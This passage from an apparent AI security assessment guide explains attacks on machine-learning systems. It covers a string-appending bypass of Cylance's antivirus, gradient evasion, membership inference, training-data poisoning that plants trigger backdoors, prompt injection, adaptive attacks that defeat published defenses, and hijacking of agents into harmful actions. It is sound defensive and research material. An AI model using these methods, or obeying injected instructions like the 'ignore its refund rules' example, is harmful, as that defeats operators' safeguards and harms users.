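They first turned on detailed logging, which showed that the program scored files from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most harmless. They then decompiled the code. The model was in an encrypted file, but the key was in the program. They didn't need to decrypt the model at first, because they could write a small program that called Cylance's scoring function on any file.

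The code converted each file into 7,000 features, many of which depended on the strings (pieces of text) inside it. Strings are easy to add to a program without changing what it does. The researchers also found a short list of program families that Cylance had exempted, apparently to correct earlier mistakes. One was an online game, later revealed to be Rocket League. They guessed that Cylance might also have trained the network to favor files resembling the game.

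They bought the game, extracted its strings and added them to the end of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool. Cylance's score for the file rose from −852 to 999. By comparing the strings with those in the decrypted model, they cut the addition from about 5 megabytes to 60 kilobytes. When they added this shorter text several times to each of 384 malicious files, Cylance classified 88.5% of them as harmless.

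BlackBerry (2019) disputed the researchers' description of the method as a universal bypass. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports that the method succeeded 50% of the time in Cylance's own tests, but says an attacker would still need little effort. Cylance added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) says the company asked an outside laboratory, SE Labs, to test the fix. In September, Skylight Cyber reported that the method still worked on the home edition.

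The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still exploit the remaining features with similar tricks. It inferred this from other kinds of neural network, but the inference was reasonable because the repair removed particular features and kept the general approach.

### Whether an assessor needs to know the internals

Someone could have found the Cylance weakness without reading any code. Strings from Fortnite worked too, so a tester who tried strings from a few popular games might well have succeeded by luck. In a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, Martijn Grooten, editor of the antivirus testing publication Virus Bulletin, said he wasn't surprised that making malware look like harmless files worked.

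Reading the code made the search much shorter. The analysis, the bypass and the blog post took about a week, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. Reading the code also showed Skylight Cyber that the bypass worked because the model relied heavily on strings. A tester who knew only that Rocket League's strings fooled the program might have recommended blocking those strings, and an attacker could then have switched to strings from another game.

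The value of knowing a model's internals varies across the studies that Tsiatsikas and colleagues review. In one, researchers converted models that run on phones into a form that let them calculate the effect of each input. Their attacks then succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for ordinary black-box attacks. In another, a black-box method evaded an Android malware detector 99% of the time with an average of 77 queries. In a third, researchers compromised 82% of 320 apps by altering images before they reached the model, which required no knowledge of the model.

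An assessor can often demonstrate a weakness without knowing a system's internals, but needs to know them to judge how far the weakness extends and whether a repair addresses its cause. Having the weights also helps in searching for backdoors, which ordinary queries can easily miss, although nobody can find a backdoor just by reading the weights.

The retailer already has the weights of the model on its tablets and can give them to its testers on the first day. A reverse engineer can separately spend a short time checking whether an outsider could extract the model from a tablet. If so, the retailer should assume that a thief could achieve the same results as the white-box tests.

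## Adversarial machine learning: attacks through what the model has learned

White-box tests of a model are part of adversarial machine learning, which studies attacks that can succeed even if the software has no bugs and nobody has stolen a password. If a spam filter has learned that emails mentioning invoices are usually genuine, a spammer can get through by mentioning an invoice.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST classification (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, the access needed and the stage at which the attack happens. The examples below apply its main classes to the retailer.

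| Attack | Goal | Access needed | Stage | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Integrity: a wrong output for a chosen input | Control of the input, plus queries or knowledge of the model | Deployment | A customer alters a photo of an intact kettle until an image model classifies it as broken |
| Poisoning | Integrity or availability: a model that learns the wrong thing | Control of some training data, or of the model itself | Training | Planted support conversations teach the assistant to grant certain refunds |
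| Membership inference | Privacy: finding out whether a record was in the training data | Queries | Deployment | Someone checks whether the retailer trained on a particular person's complaint |
| Direct prompt injection | Any of the above, or misuse: output the owner has prohibited | A chat window | Deployment | A customer tells the assistant to ignore its refund rules |
| Indirect prompt injection | Integrity, privacy or availability | Control of content the model will read | Deployment | A supplier hides an instruction in a product page |

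Model extraction is another privacy attack in this scheme. Direct and indirect prompt injection are likely to harm different parties. A customer who injects a prompt directly is attacking the retailer, while a supplier who plants one in a product page may be attacking the customer who asks about the product.

### Evasion as an optimization problem

Suppose the retailer uses an image model to check customers' photographs of damaged goods. Researchers usually write an evasion attack on such a model as a problem to solve:

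maximize *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), subject to |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every feature *i*

Here *x* is the original photograph, *f* is the model and *y* is the correct answer, "intact". The loss *L* increases as the model's output gets further from the correct answer. The attacker chooses *δ*, the change to each feature (in this case, the brightness of each pixel). The limit *ε* (epsilon) keeps every change small enough that a person would still see an intact kettle.

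The calculation is easiest to follow for a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. Suppose the retailer uses one that flags a refund claim as suspicious when the score is above zero. It has 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. A dishonest customer can change each feature by up to 0.05.

To lower the score as much as possible, the customer reduces every feature with a positive weight by 0.05 and raises every feature with a negative weight by 0.05. Each change lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so 1,000 of them lower it by 5. A claim that scored 3 now scores −2 and passes.

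The attack works because all 1,000 small changes push the score in the same direction. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.16. With ten features instead of 1,000, the customer could shift the score by only 0.05.

In a neural network, the best direction in which to change each feature depends on the values of the others. An attacker with the weights can calculate the gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each feature affects the loss. The fast gradient sign method changes every feature by *ε* in the direction that raises the loss. For the linear classifier, this is the best possible attack. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and returning any feature that has moved by more than *ε* to the limit. On a neural network, it usually finds a better attack than the single-step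 method, but not always the best possible one.

An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and observing how the model's scores change. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also develop the attack on a substitute model and then try it on the real one, as Microsoft's red team did with the model that approved cloud resources.

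Attackers have less freedom when a model's input features describe something that has to keep working. For example, changing the recorded size of a network message without changing the message itself produces data that no real traffic could match. Skylight Cyber evaded Cylance's antivirus by adding strings to malicious files, which changed the features without stopping the files from working.

### Guessing who was in the training data

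Membership inference uses the fact that training lowers a model's loss on the examples it learns from. In the simplest version, the attacker measures the model's loss on a record and guesses that the record was in the training data if the loss is below a threshold, such as the average loss on training examples.

For a language model, the loss on a text is the average of −ln(*p*) over its tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave each token based on the tokens before it. If the model gave every token in one customer's complaint a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If it gave every token in another complaint a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30. With a threshold of 1.5, the attacker would guess that the first complaint was in the training data and the second wasn't.

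This method is sometimes wrong because a complaint full of stock phrases has a low loss whether or not the retailer trained on it. More careful attackers therefore train other models, some with the record and some without, and check which group's results are closer to the target's.

Knowing that a person's record was in the training data can reveal something private. If a hospital trained a model only on records of patients with a rare disease, anyone in the training data probably has that disease. Membership inference can also help an attacker extract training text from a language model by identifying which of its outputs are likely to be memorized.

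Differential privacy is a training method that limits what anyone can learn about a single record. In its basic form, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^*ε*. (This *ε* is unrelated to the one that limits changes in an evasion attack.) A small *ε* gives strong protection but usually makes the model less accurate, so organizations often choose large values. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release, which under the basic definition would permit a factor of about 330 million.

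The actual leakage may be much lower than this worst-case limit. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring it by attacking the model. The retailer's testers could add invented customer records to the training data, then check whether the finished model reveals them.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

Some poisoning attacks make a model worse at everything, which ordinary accuracy checks usually reveal. Others affect only a few chosen inputs or create a backdoor.

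The best-known real cases involve systems that kept learning from input anyone could send. In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay off Twitter after users poisoned it in less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. If the retailer regularly retrains its assistant on customers' chats, customers could poison it in a similar way.

Developers train large language models mostly on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier researchers generally assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data to poison a model. That would make larger models harder to poison, since developers train them on more text.

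*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the success of a poisoning attack depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

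The researchers tested for the backdoor by measuring perplexity with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher for less predictable text, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase was above 200 for every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack didn't work.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker who needed 0.1%, as one earlier study assumed, would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

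Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack needed roughly the same number of poisoned examples whether the training data contained 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

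The fine-tuned models behaved normally without the trigger, and usually did so even when given a very similar phrase. A tester who guessed almost the right phrase would probably see nothing unusual.

The figure of 250 may not apply generally. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and the largest commercial models have far more than 13 billion parameters. The researchers also put the documents directly into the training data, while a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. They didn't test whether the backdoors in their pretrained models would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

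Even so, the study gives good reason not to rely on a large dataset to dilute a few bad documents. The retailer should know where its training conversations came from and who could have added to them. Dataset publishers can also provide cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that show whether a file has changed since publication, though these can't reveal poison that was already in the file when it was published.

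### Why prompt injection has no such formula

The evasion formula depends on a sensible measure of how much an input has changed, and text doesn't have one. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a customer can rewrite an entire complaint without changing its meaning. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which a chatbot refused a request containing a forbidden word but answered when the word was drawn as a picture made of keyboard characters.

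A prompt injection doesn't have to resemble a harmless original. The supplier can write anything on the product page, at any length and in any language. No value of *ε* limits what the supplier can write, so testers have no bounded set of inputs to search for the worst case.

Researchers can choose a measurable sign of success and search for text that makes that sign more likely, but there are far too many possible texts to search thoroughly. GCG, a gradient-based method, makes 256,000 queries (512 at each of 500 steps) when searching for a string of only 20 tokens. If GCG fails, a person may still succeed with an ordinary paragraph.

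Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection. An attacker typed part of a database command into a web form, and the website inserted it into its own command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately. The database then parses the command, or works out its structure, before adding the text, so nothing the user types can become part of the command.

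Language models have no parser that does this. As Allahbakhsh and colleagues explain, the developer's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved documents often reach the model as one stream of natural language. The retailer's software can put markers around a product page to label it as untrusted, but the model receives the markers as more tokens in the same stream. Developers can train a model to respect the markers most of the time, but an attacker can look for text that makes the model ignore them.

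It is also hard to specify in advance which sentences the assistant should treat as instructions. Suppose the retailer's returns policy includes the sentence "Refund damaged kettles without asking for a receipt." The assistant should follow this sentence in the policy but ignore it on a supplier's page. A filter that removed every instruction from retrieved documents would remove the returns policy too.

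Attackers can also use images. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that accepted both images and text. It usually refused to help with illegal activities when the testers typed the request, but often complied when they put the same instructions on an image.

In Microsoft's Phi-3 family, the larger models generally followed instructions better, which Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest can also make models easier to jailbreak.

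### Testing a defense against an attacker who adapts

Developers often test a defense by running a fixed list of known attacks (a static test). An adaptive attacker instead studies the defense and changes the attack to get around it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defenses were originally reported to have attack success rates close to zero.

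The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used four kinds of attack. The first followed gradients. The second trained a language model to write better attacks by rewarding it for those that worked. The third repeatedly modified the most successful prompts. The fourth was an online contest with more than 500 human participants. The table gives results from the automated attacks.

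| Type of defense | How it is supposed to work | Result of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions or markers help the model stick to its task | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95% success. RPO: 96% to 98% |
| Training on attacks | The model learns to resist examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%. StruQ: success in every case tested. MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Filtering | A separate model looks for malicious inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%. PIGuard: 71% |
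| Secret checks | A hidden test shows whether outside text has changed the model's task | Data Sentinel: bypassed in every case. MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Some of the same defenses had looked excellent in static tests. Known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. A retailer that chose a product based on those figures would have known very little about how well it would withstand a determined attacker.

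The MELON result also suggests that keeping a defense secret doesn't help much. MELON runs the model a second time with a different task. If the model makes the same tool calls, that suggests outside text is controlling it. The automated search often found ways around this check without any information about the defense.

On a selected set of scenarios, contest participants collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the automated search. Hundreds of people were competing, so this doesn't mean that a typical person is better than the search. But a company with a public chatbot is in a similar position, because only one of its many users has to find an attack that works.

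These percentages don't predict how often a dishonest customer would succeed. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and the search used against filters also had access to the filter's confidence score, which a customer normally can't see. The percentages don't show which defense is best either, because the researchers tested the defenses on different tasks. Repeated attempts also affect how to interpret a success rate.

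The study still makes a convincing case against relying on static tests. According to the study, filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, as long as they aren't the only protection. As with any security test, passing an adaptive test doesn't prove that a defense is secure.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Much adversarial machine learning research assumes that attackers use sophisticated optimization. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that actual attackers generally use much simpler methods.

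Part of Apruzzese and colleagues' evidence comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The detector used machine learning to examine images of web pages and passed uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 uncertain pages, the researchers identified 100 that seemed designed to evade the detector. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as cropping, masking or blurring images and stretching logos, and nothing suggested that they had used optimization.

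Fraud against face recognition looks similar. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Prosecutors later accused a New Jersey man of using wigs to get fake driver's licenses through ID.me's checks, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

Bullwinkel and colleagues agree with Apruzzese and colleagues, based on Microsoft's own tests, in which basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based methods and sometimes better. Gradient-based methods need a lot of computation and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial products don't provide. Handwritten jailbreaks also circulate much more widely on online forums than strings produced by methods such as GCG. Microsoft's team therefore recommends trying simple techniques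 first and attacking the whole system.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about software that detects network intrusions. Outsiders can't normally see such a detector's gradients or send it test queries. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues as finding no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to evade one.

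The phishing evidence is limited, though, because Apruzzese and colleagues looked only at pages the detector could not classify confidently. A more sophisticated attack might have caused the detector to classify a page as harmless, and the analysts would never have seen it. The sample therefore shows that simple attacks are common, but not how rare sophisticated ones are.

Testers can have good reasons to compute gradients even if real attackers never do. White-box attacks test the worst case, as NIST argues, and an attacker may find the same weakness another way. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that someone without gradients could follow much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. Gradients make the search faster, so a tester with the weights may find a weakness much sooner than an outsider would.

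Optimized attacks have also shown that many defenses didn't work. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and got around seven of them. Some defenses had made the gradients useless to standard attacks without removing the inputs that fooled the model, and a different search method still found those inputs. Without such tests, a company could easily have bought one of these defenses and believed it was protected.

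However, the "worst case" in an optimized test is the worst only within the limit the tester has chosen. Stretching a logo can change many pixels by far more than a typical *ε*, yet a person may still recognize the bank. A phishing detector could therefore pass a demanding gradient-based test and fail against someone with basic image-editing software, so testing with optimized attacks doesn't replace testing with the simple ones that criminals already use.

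The choice between gradients and handwritten prompts matters less for language models. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient-based attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly with words. Their results support Microsoft's advice to try handwritten attacks, but also show that testers need to keep adapting those attacks to the defense.

The retailer should start with low-effort attacks that its customers and suppliers could plausibly attempt. It has good reason to pay for optimized attacks on the image model if a thief could copy that model from a shop tablet. Before buying a filter for the support assistant, it should have testers who know how the filter works try to bypass it.

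## Data science: measuring how often an attack works

If testers send the retailer's assistant the same message twice, it may issue a refund once and refuse once, because a language model usually picks each token partly at random. One successful prompt therefore proves that an attack is possible but is weak evidence of how often it works. An attack that succeeds on its only attempt could have a true success rate as low as 5%, since an attack with that rate would still succeed on the first attempt one time in 20. The evidence is weaker still if the testers tried 30 other prompts first and didn't write them down.

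The apparent success may also be a mistake by the grader, the person or program that decides whether each attempt succeeded. Data scientists help with both problems by estimating the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) and its margin of error.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker with a chat window can usually try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the others. The probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is then:

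1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If an attack works 2% of the time, the chance of 100 failures in a row is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. A dishonest customer who opens 100 chats will probably get a refund. A tester who tried the same attack ten times would most likely have seen it fail every time.

If an attack fails in all 50 attempts, its true success rate may still be above zero, but testers can be 95% confident that it is no higher than 5.8%. This limit is the rate at which 50 straight failures would happen 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer, 6%. At a rate of 5.8%, an attacker would have a better than even chance of success within 12 attempts.

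Testers need the same arithmetic to check a repair. If the retailer tries to fix the attack that works 2% of the time, but the repair does nothing, there is still a 36% chance that the next 50 attempts will all fail. Testers would need to see 149 failed attempts in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

### When attempts are not independent

These formulas stop working when one attempt affects the next. A customer who rewrites the message after each refusal will probably improve with practice. If the retailer blocks an account after five suspicious messages, that customer can't make further attempts. Earlier messages in a chat also affect later ones because they are part of the model's input. If the retailer's software turns off the randomness or returns a stored reply, 50 identical prompts count as about one attempt.

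Differences between targets also matter, even if nobody learns anything. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time on average across 100 kinds of refund request. If the rate is 2% for every kind, an attacker who tries each kind 100 times should succeed at least once with about 87 of them. But if the rate is 4% for half of them and zero for the rest, the attacker should succeed with only about 49. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for such variation by giving the success probability a range of plausible values (a beta distribution) instead of one fixed number.

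As with a benchmark score, 50 failures with one prompt put no limit on how well a better prompt might work.

### The agent-hijacking evaluation

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, an experiment that shows how much a success rate depends on the testers. The experiment tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for hijacking, which here means indirect prompt injection that gets an agent to do something harmful.

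The testers used AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich with four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. In each scenario, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the agent comes across data containing an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Red teamers from the US institute and its British counterpart then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best worked 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the workspace tasks and measured them on other tasks, so the 81% doesn't come from tailoring an attack to the test tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

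To study repetition, the testers took five malicious tasks with an average success rate of 57% and attempted each attack 25 times. The average rose to 80% when one success in 25 attempts was enough. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, nearly every attack would have worked at least once. The average was most likely lower because some attacks almost never worked, even when repeated.

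The average also does not show how much the tasks differ in harm. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. The data theft had a low success rate but would do more harm than the email to a stranger. Downloading and running a malicious script was both dangerous and likely to succeed, so it probably deserved attention first.

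Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model now. About a year later, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported on a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and succeeded at least once against every model. Because each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, a single success shows that a model can be hijacked but not how easily. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way around, so the retailer's testers would learn little about a strong model from prompts that worked on a weak one.

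### Automated graders

Grading is easy when a successful attack leaves a record. For example, testers can check the payment log to see whether an attack obtained an undeserved refund. If the goal is a harmful answer, someone has to read the responses, and when there are thousands, testers often give the job to another language model.

Suppose this grader catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures. It reports a success rate of 14%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction dating from 1978, which in this case amounts to:

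true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.106

The true rate is therefore about 10.6%. In 1,000 attempts, about 106 would really succeed, and the grader would catch 95 of them. It would also flag 45 of the 894 failures, so nearly a third of its reported successes would be false.

To learn the grader's error rates, the testers need people to label a sample of responses. If they label 100 real successes and 100 failures, the margin-of-error formula from Lee and colleagues gives a range of about 4% to 15% for the attack's true success rate. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so in this example labeling more failures would narrow the range more than labeling more successes.

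False alarms add up when an attacker makes many attempts. With the same grader, an attack that never works would have a 99.4% chance of at least one reported success in 100 attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a similar problem with Best-of-N, which sends many slightly altered versions of a prompt (up to 10,000 in this study). In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after correction for false alarms. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

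That study compared four automated graders with human labels on 6,642 responses. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the graders did only slightly better than a coin flip. Combining them didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes.

The coin-flip result probably understates graders' overall accuracy. People labeled only responses that another automated grader had flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the plain refusals that any grader should get right. The errors are still a serious problem because testers count flagged responses as successful attacks.

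A grader's errors can also make one model look safer than another when it isn't. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attacks on two systems each have a true success rate of 50%, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the grader counts more failed attacks as successes on the first system and misses more real successes on the second. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises testers not to assume that a grader's error rates on one model apply to another.

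### Comparing published success rates

Published success rates often cannot be compared. Many researchers report the share of goals that an attack achieved at least once, rather than the share of attempts that succeeded. They can raise the reported figure just by allowing more attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 89% for their method of varying a model's settings and 31% for GCG, the gradient-based attack. Huang's method got 392 responses to each request, while GCG got one. Even an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

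Sending the same request repeatedly, without any jailbreak, can work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request 50 times to Llama 2 7B, an open model, at a setting that made its output unusually random. They counted at least one success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model, but that study used a different grader.

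The requests can be a poor test. Chu and colleagues included ten requests about political activities that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering only one of them would clearly break the rules.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the choice of grader can change a result. The researchers translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A grader that only checked for refusal phrases reported 96.0% success, while a language model that judged whether the answers were specific and convincing reported 2.7%. The researchers read 50 final responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses contained no refusal, but they gave no help with doing harm.

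Nguyen and colleagues also reversed a ranking by changing the number of attempts. On Vicuna, another open model, an attack that repeatedly rewrote the request had a 64% success rate, compared with 32% for one that wrapped the request in a science-fiction story. The rewriting attack had up to 25 attempts per request and the story attack had one. When both had at most five, the story attack's success rate was 66% and the rewriting attack's was 16%. The change also cut the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could make, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

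The study covered only 50 requests and three small models, and the researchers didn't repeat the full experiment, so the exact percentages may not be reliable. But the 93-point gap between graders is far too large to be due to chance.

An attack's settings can matter just as much. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 36 versions of an attack that teaches a model a made-up code and then uses the code to make harmful requests. The best version succeeded on 81% of requests to the open model Mistral-7B, about five times the average for all versions, so that figure overstates how well a typical version works. It also understates what someone could achieve by trying all 36, because every request succeeded with at least one version.

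FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, instead estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the cost varied more than a hundredfold among four leading models. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak that cost less than an estimated $14,000. Cost is useful because a company can compare it with what an attacker stands to gain, but a more skillful team might find a cheaper attack.

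### What PyRIT and garak automate

Testers can use software to repeat attacks instead of typing each prompt by hand. NVIDIA's garak is a scanner that sends a model a library of known attacks, checks the replies with automatic detectors and reports how often each attack worked. Microsoft's PyRIT is a framework for writing custom attacks. It can translate or encode prompts, hold a long conversation with the target, grade the replies and keep a record. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) recommends garak for scanning a model broadly and PyRIT for attacks that take several messages. Both tools had new releases in the fall of 2026.

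These tools can't determine what counts as a failure. CSET (2024) made this point about PyRIT and Inspect, a similar framework from the UK AI Safety Institute, after that year's DEF CON conference. Participants in a red-teaming contest there had to show that their prompts were statistically likely to produce bad outputs, a much higher standard than finding one bad answer. Even so, a team of judges worked all weekend to evaluate every report by hand.

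At the retailer, someone has to decide whether a $20 goodwill voucher counts as an undeserved refund. Someone also has to connect the scanning tool to the whole assistant, because scanning the model alone would never reach the refund tool. An expert should check a sample of the grades and follow up odd replies that suggest an attack the library doesn't contain. A scan with a fixed library is also a static test, so a clean result can miss attacks that an adaptive attacker would find, as happened with published defenses.

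### Recording a behavioral finding

Allahbakhsh and colleagues list what a report should contain when an attacker can make a model violate an operational objective, even if the attack works only sometimes. The table applies their list to an invented finding at the retailer.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker's access | A customer with an ordinary account and the chat window |
| Conditions | The exact message, which falsely claims that a manager approved a late refund; the model version, settings and standing instructions; a new chat for every attempt |
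| Behavior and rate | The assistant issued the refund in 18 of 200 attempts, or 9% (95% interval: 6% to 14%), according to the payment log. It issued none in 200 attempts without the false claim |
| Objective violated | The assistant never refunds an order after the returns period without a manager's approval |
| Impact | A loss of up to $500 per refund, which other customers could repeat |
| Repair | The refund tool checks the order date and looks for the approval in the staff system |

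The testers should also report how many other messages they tried and when they decided to stop. If they tried 40 messages and reported only the best, that message's 9% success rate is probably slightly higher than its true rate, and they should measure it again with new attempts.

The type of repair determines how to test it. If the retailer only rewords the assistant's instructions, the testers have to measure the attack's success rate again. If the refund tool checks the date and the approval, the testers can send a late order directly to the tool and see whether the tool rejects it. This takes a few minutes and no statistics.

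### Severity scores

Companies usually rank conventional vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each one a score from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 combines the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability with how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw.

CVSS doesn't include an attack's success rate. Testers rate the attack's complexity as low if the attacker can expect repeatable success, or high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. An attack that works 9% of the time doesn't clearly fit either description. If the testers treat the late refund as a serious loss of integrity and nothing else, it scores 6.5 with low complexity and 5.3 with high complexity. Once they have chosen a complexity rating, the score would be the same whether the attack worked 1% or 90% of the time.

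*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) adds that organizations interpret the CVSS criteria differently, and that someone has to manually update the part of the score meant to reflect changing conditions. Manual updating is especially awkward for a rented model, because a new version from the supplier could change the success rate overnight.

OWASP's proposed scoring system for AI agents, AIVSS, starts with a CVSS score and adjusts it using ten factors that can make an agent more dangerous. According to *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, a short guide to version 0.8 from March 2026, these include the agent's autonomy, the range of its tools and whether the flaw appears inconsistently. Inconsistent flaws are harder for defenders to detect but also less useful to attackers, so this factor can't replace a measured success rate.

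0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10. The number of vendors and models a jailbreak affects carries 40% of the weight, and the rest depends on how many subjects it works for and how dangerous the output is. This makes sense for comparing jailbreaks that threaten the whole industry, but a trick that works only on the retailer's assistant would score low even if it cost the retailer a lot of money.

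On June 30, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. The rating runs from 0 to 4 and is based on four factors: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to find. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, it is rated 0 and the scoring stops.

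Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today it would score 0, because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to rate misuse of a general model, but it doesn't suit the refund attack, which doesn't give anyone hacking ability.

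A formula won't settle every disagreement about severity. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, writes that AI labs listen to outside testers but dispute how severe their findings are and decide alone when to update their safeguards. The retailer can avoid some of this argument by keeping the success rate and the loss separate. At a 9% success rate and $500 per refund, each attempt is worth up to $45 on average to a dishonest customer, and refund desk staff can understand that figure without a severity score.

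## Attacks that cross the specialisms, step by step

An attack on an AI system often takes several steps, so the success rate of one step measures only part of the attack. Security engineers call these steps an attack chain when each uses what the previous one gained. One specialist can sometimes carry out the whole chain. A penetration tester, for example, could have carried out the FFmpeg attack on the video application alone. The attack on Cylance's antivirus needed reverse engineering to decompile the code, then adversarial machine learning to fool the neural network.

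### An Azure service, 2020

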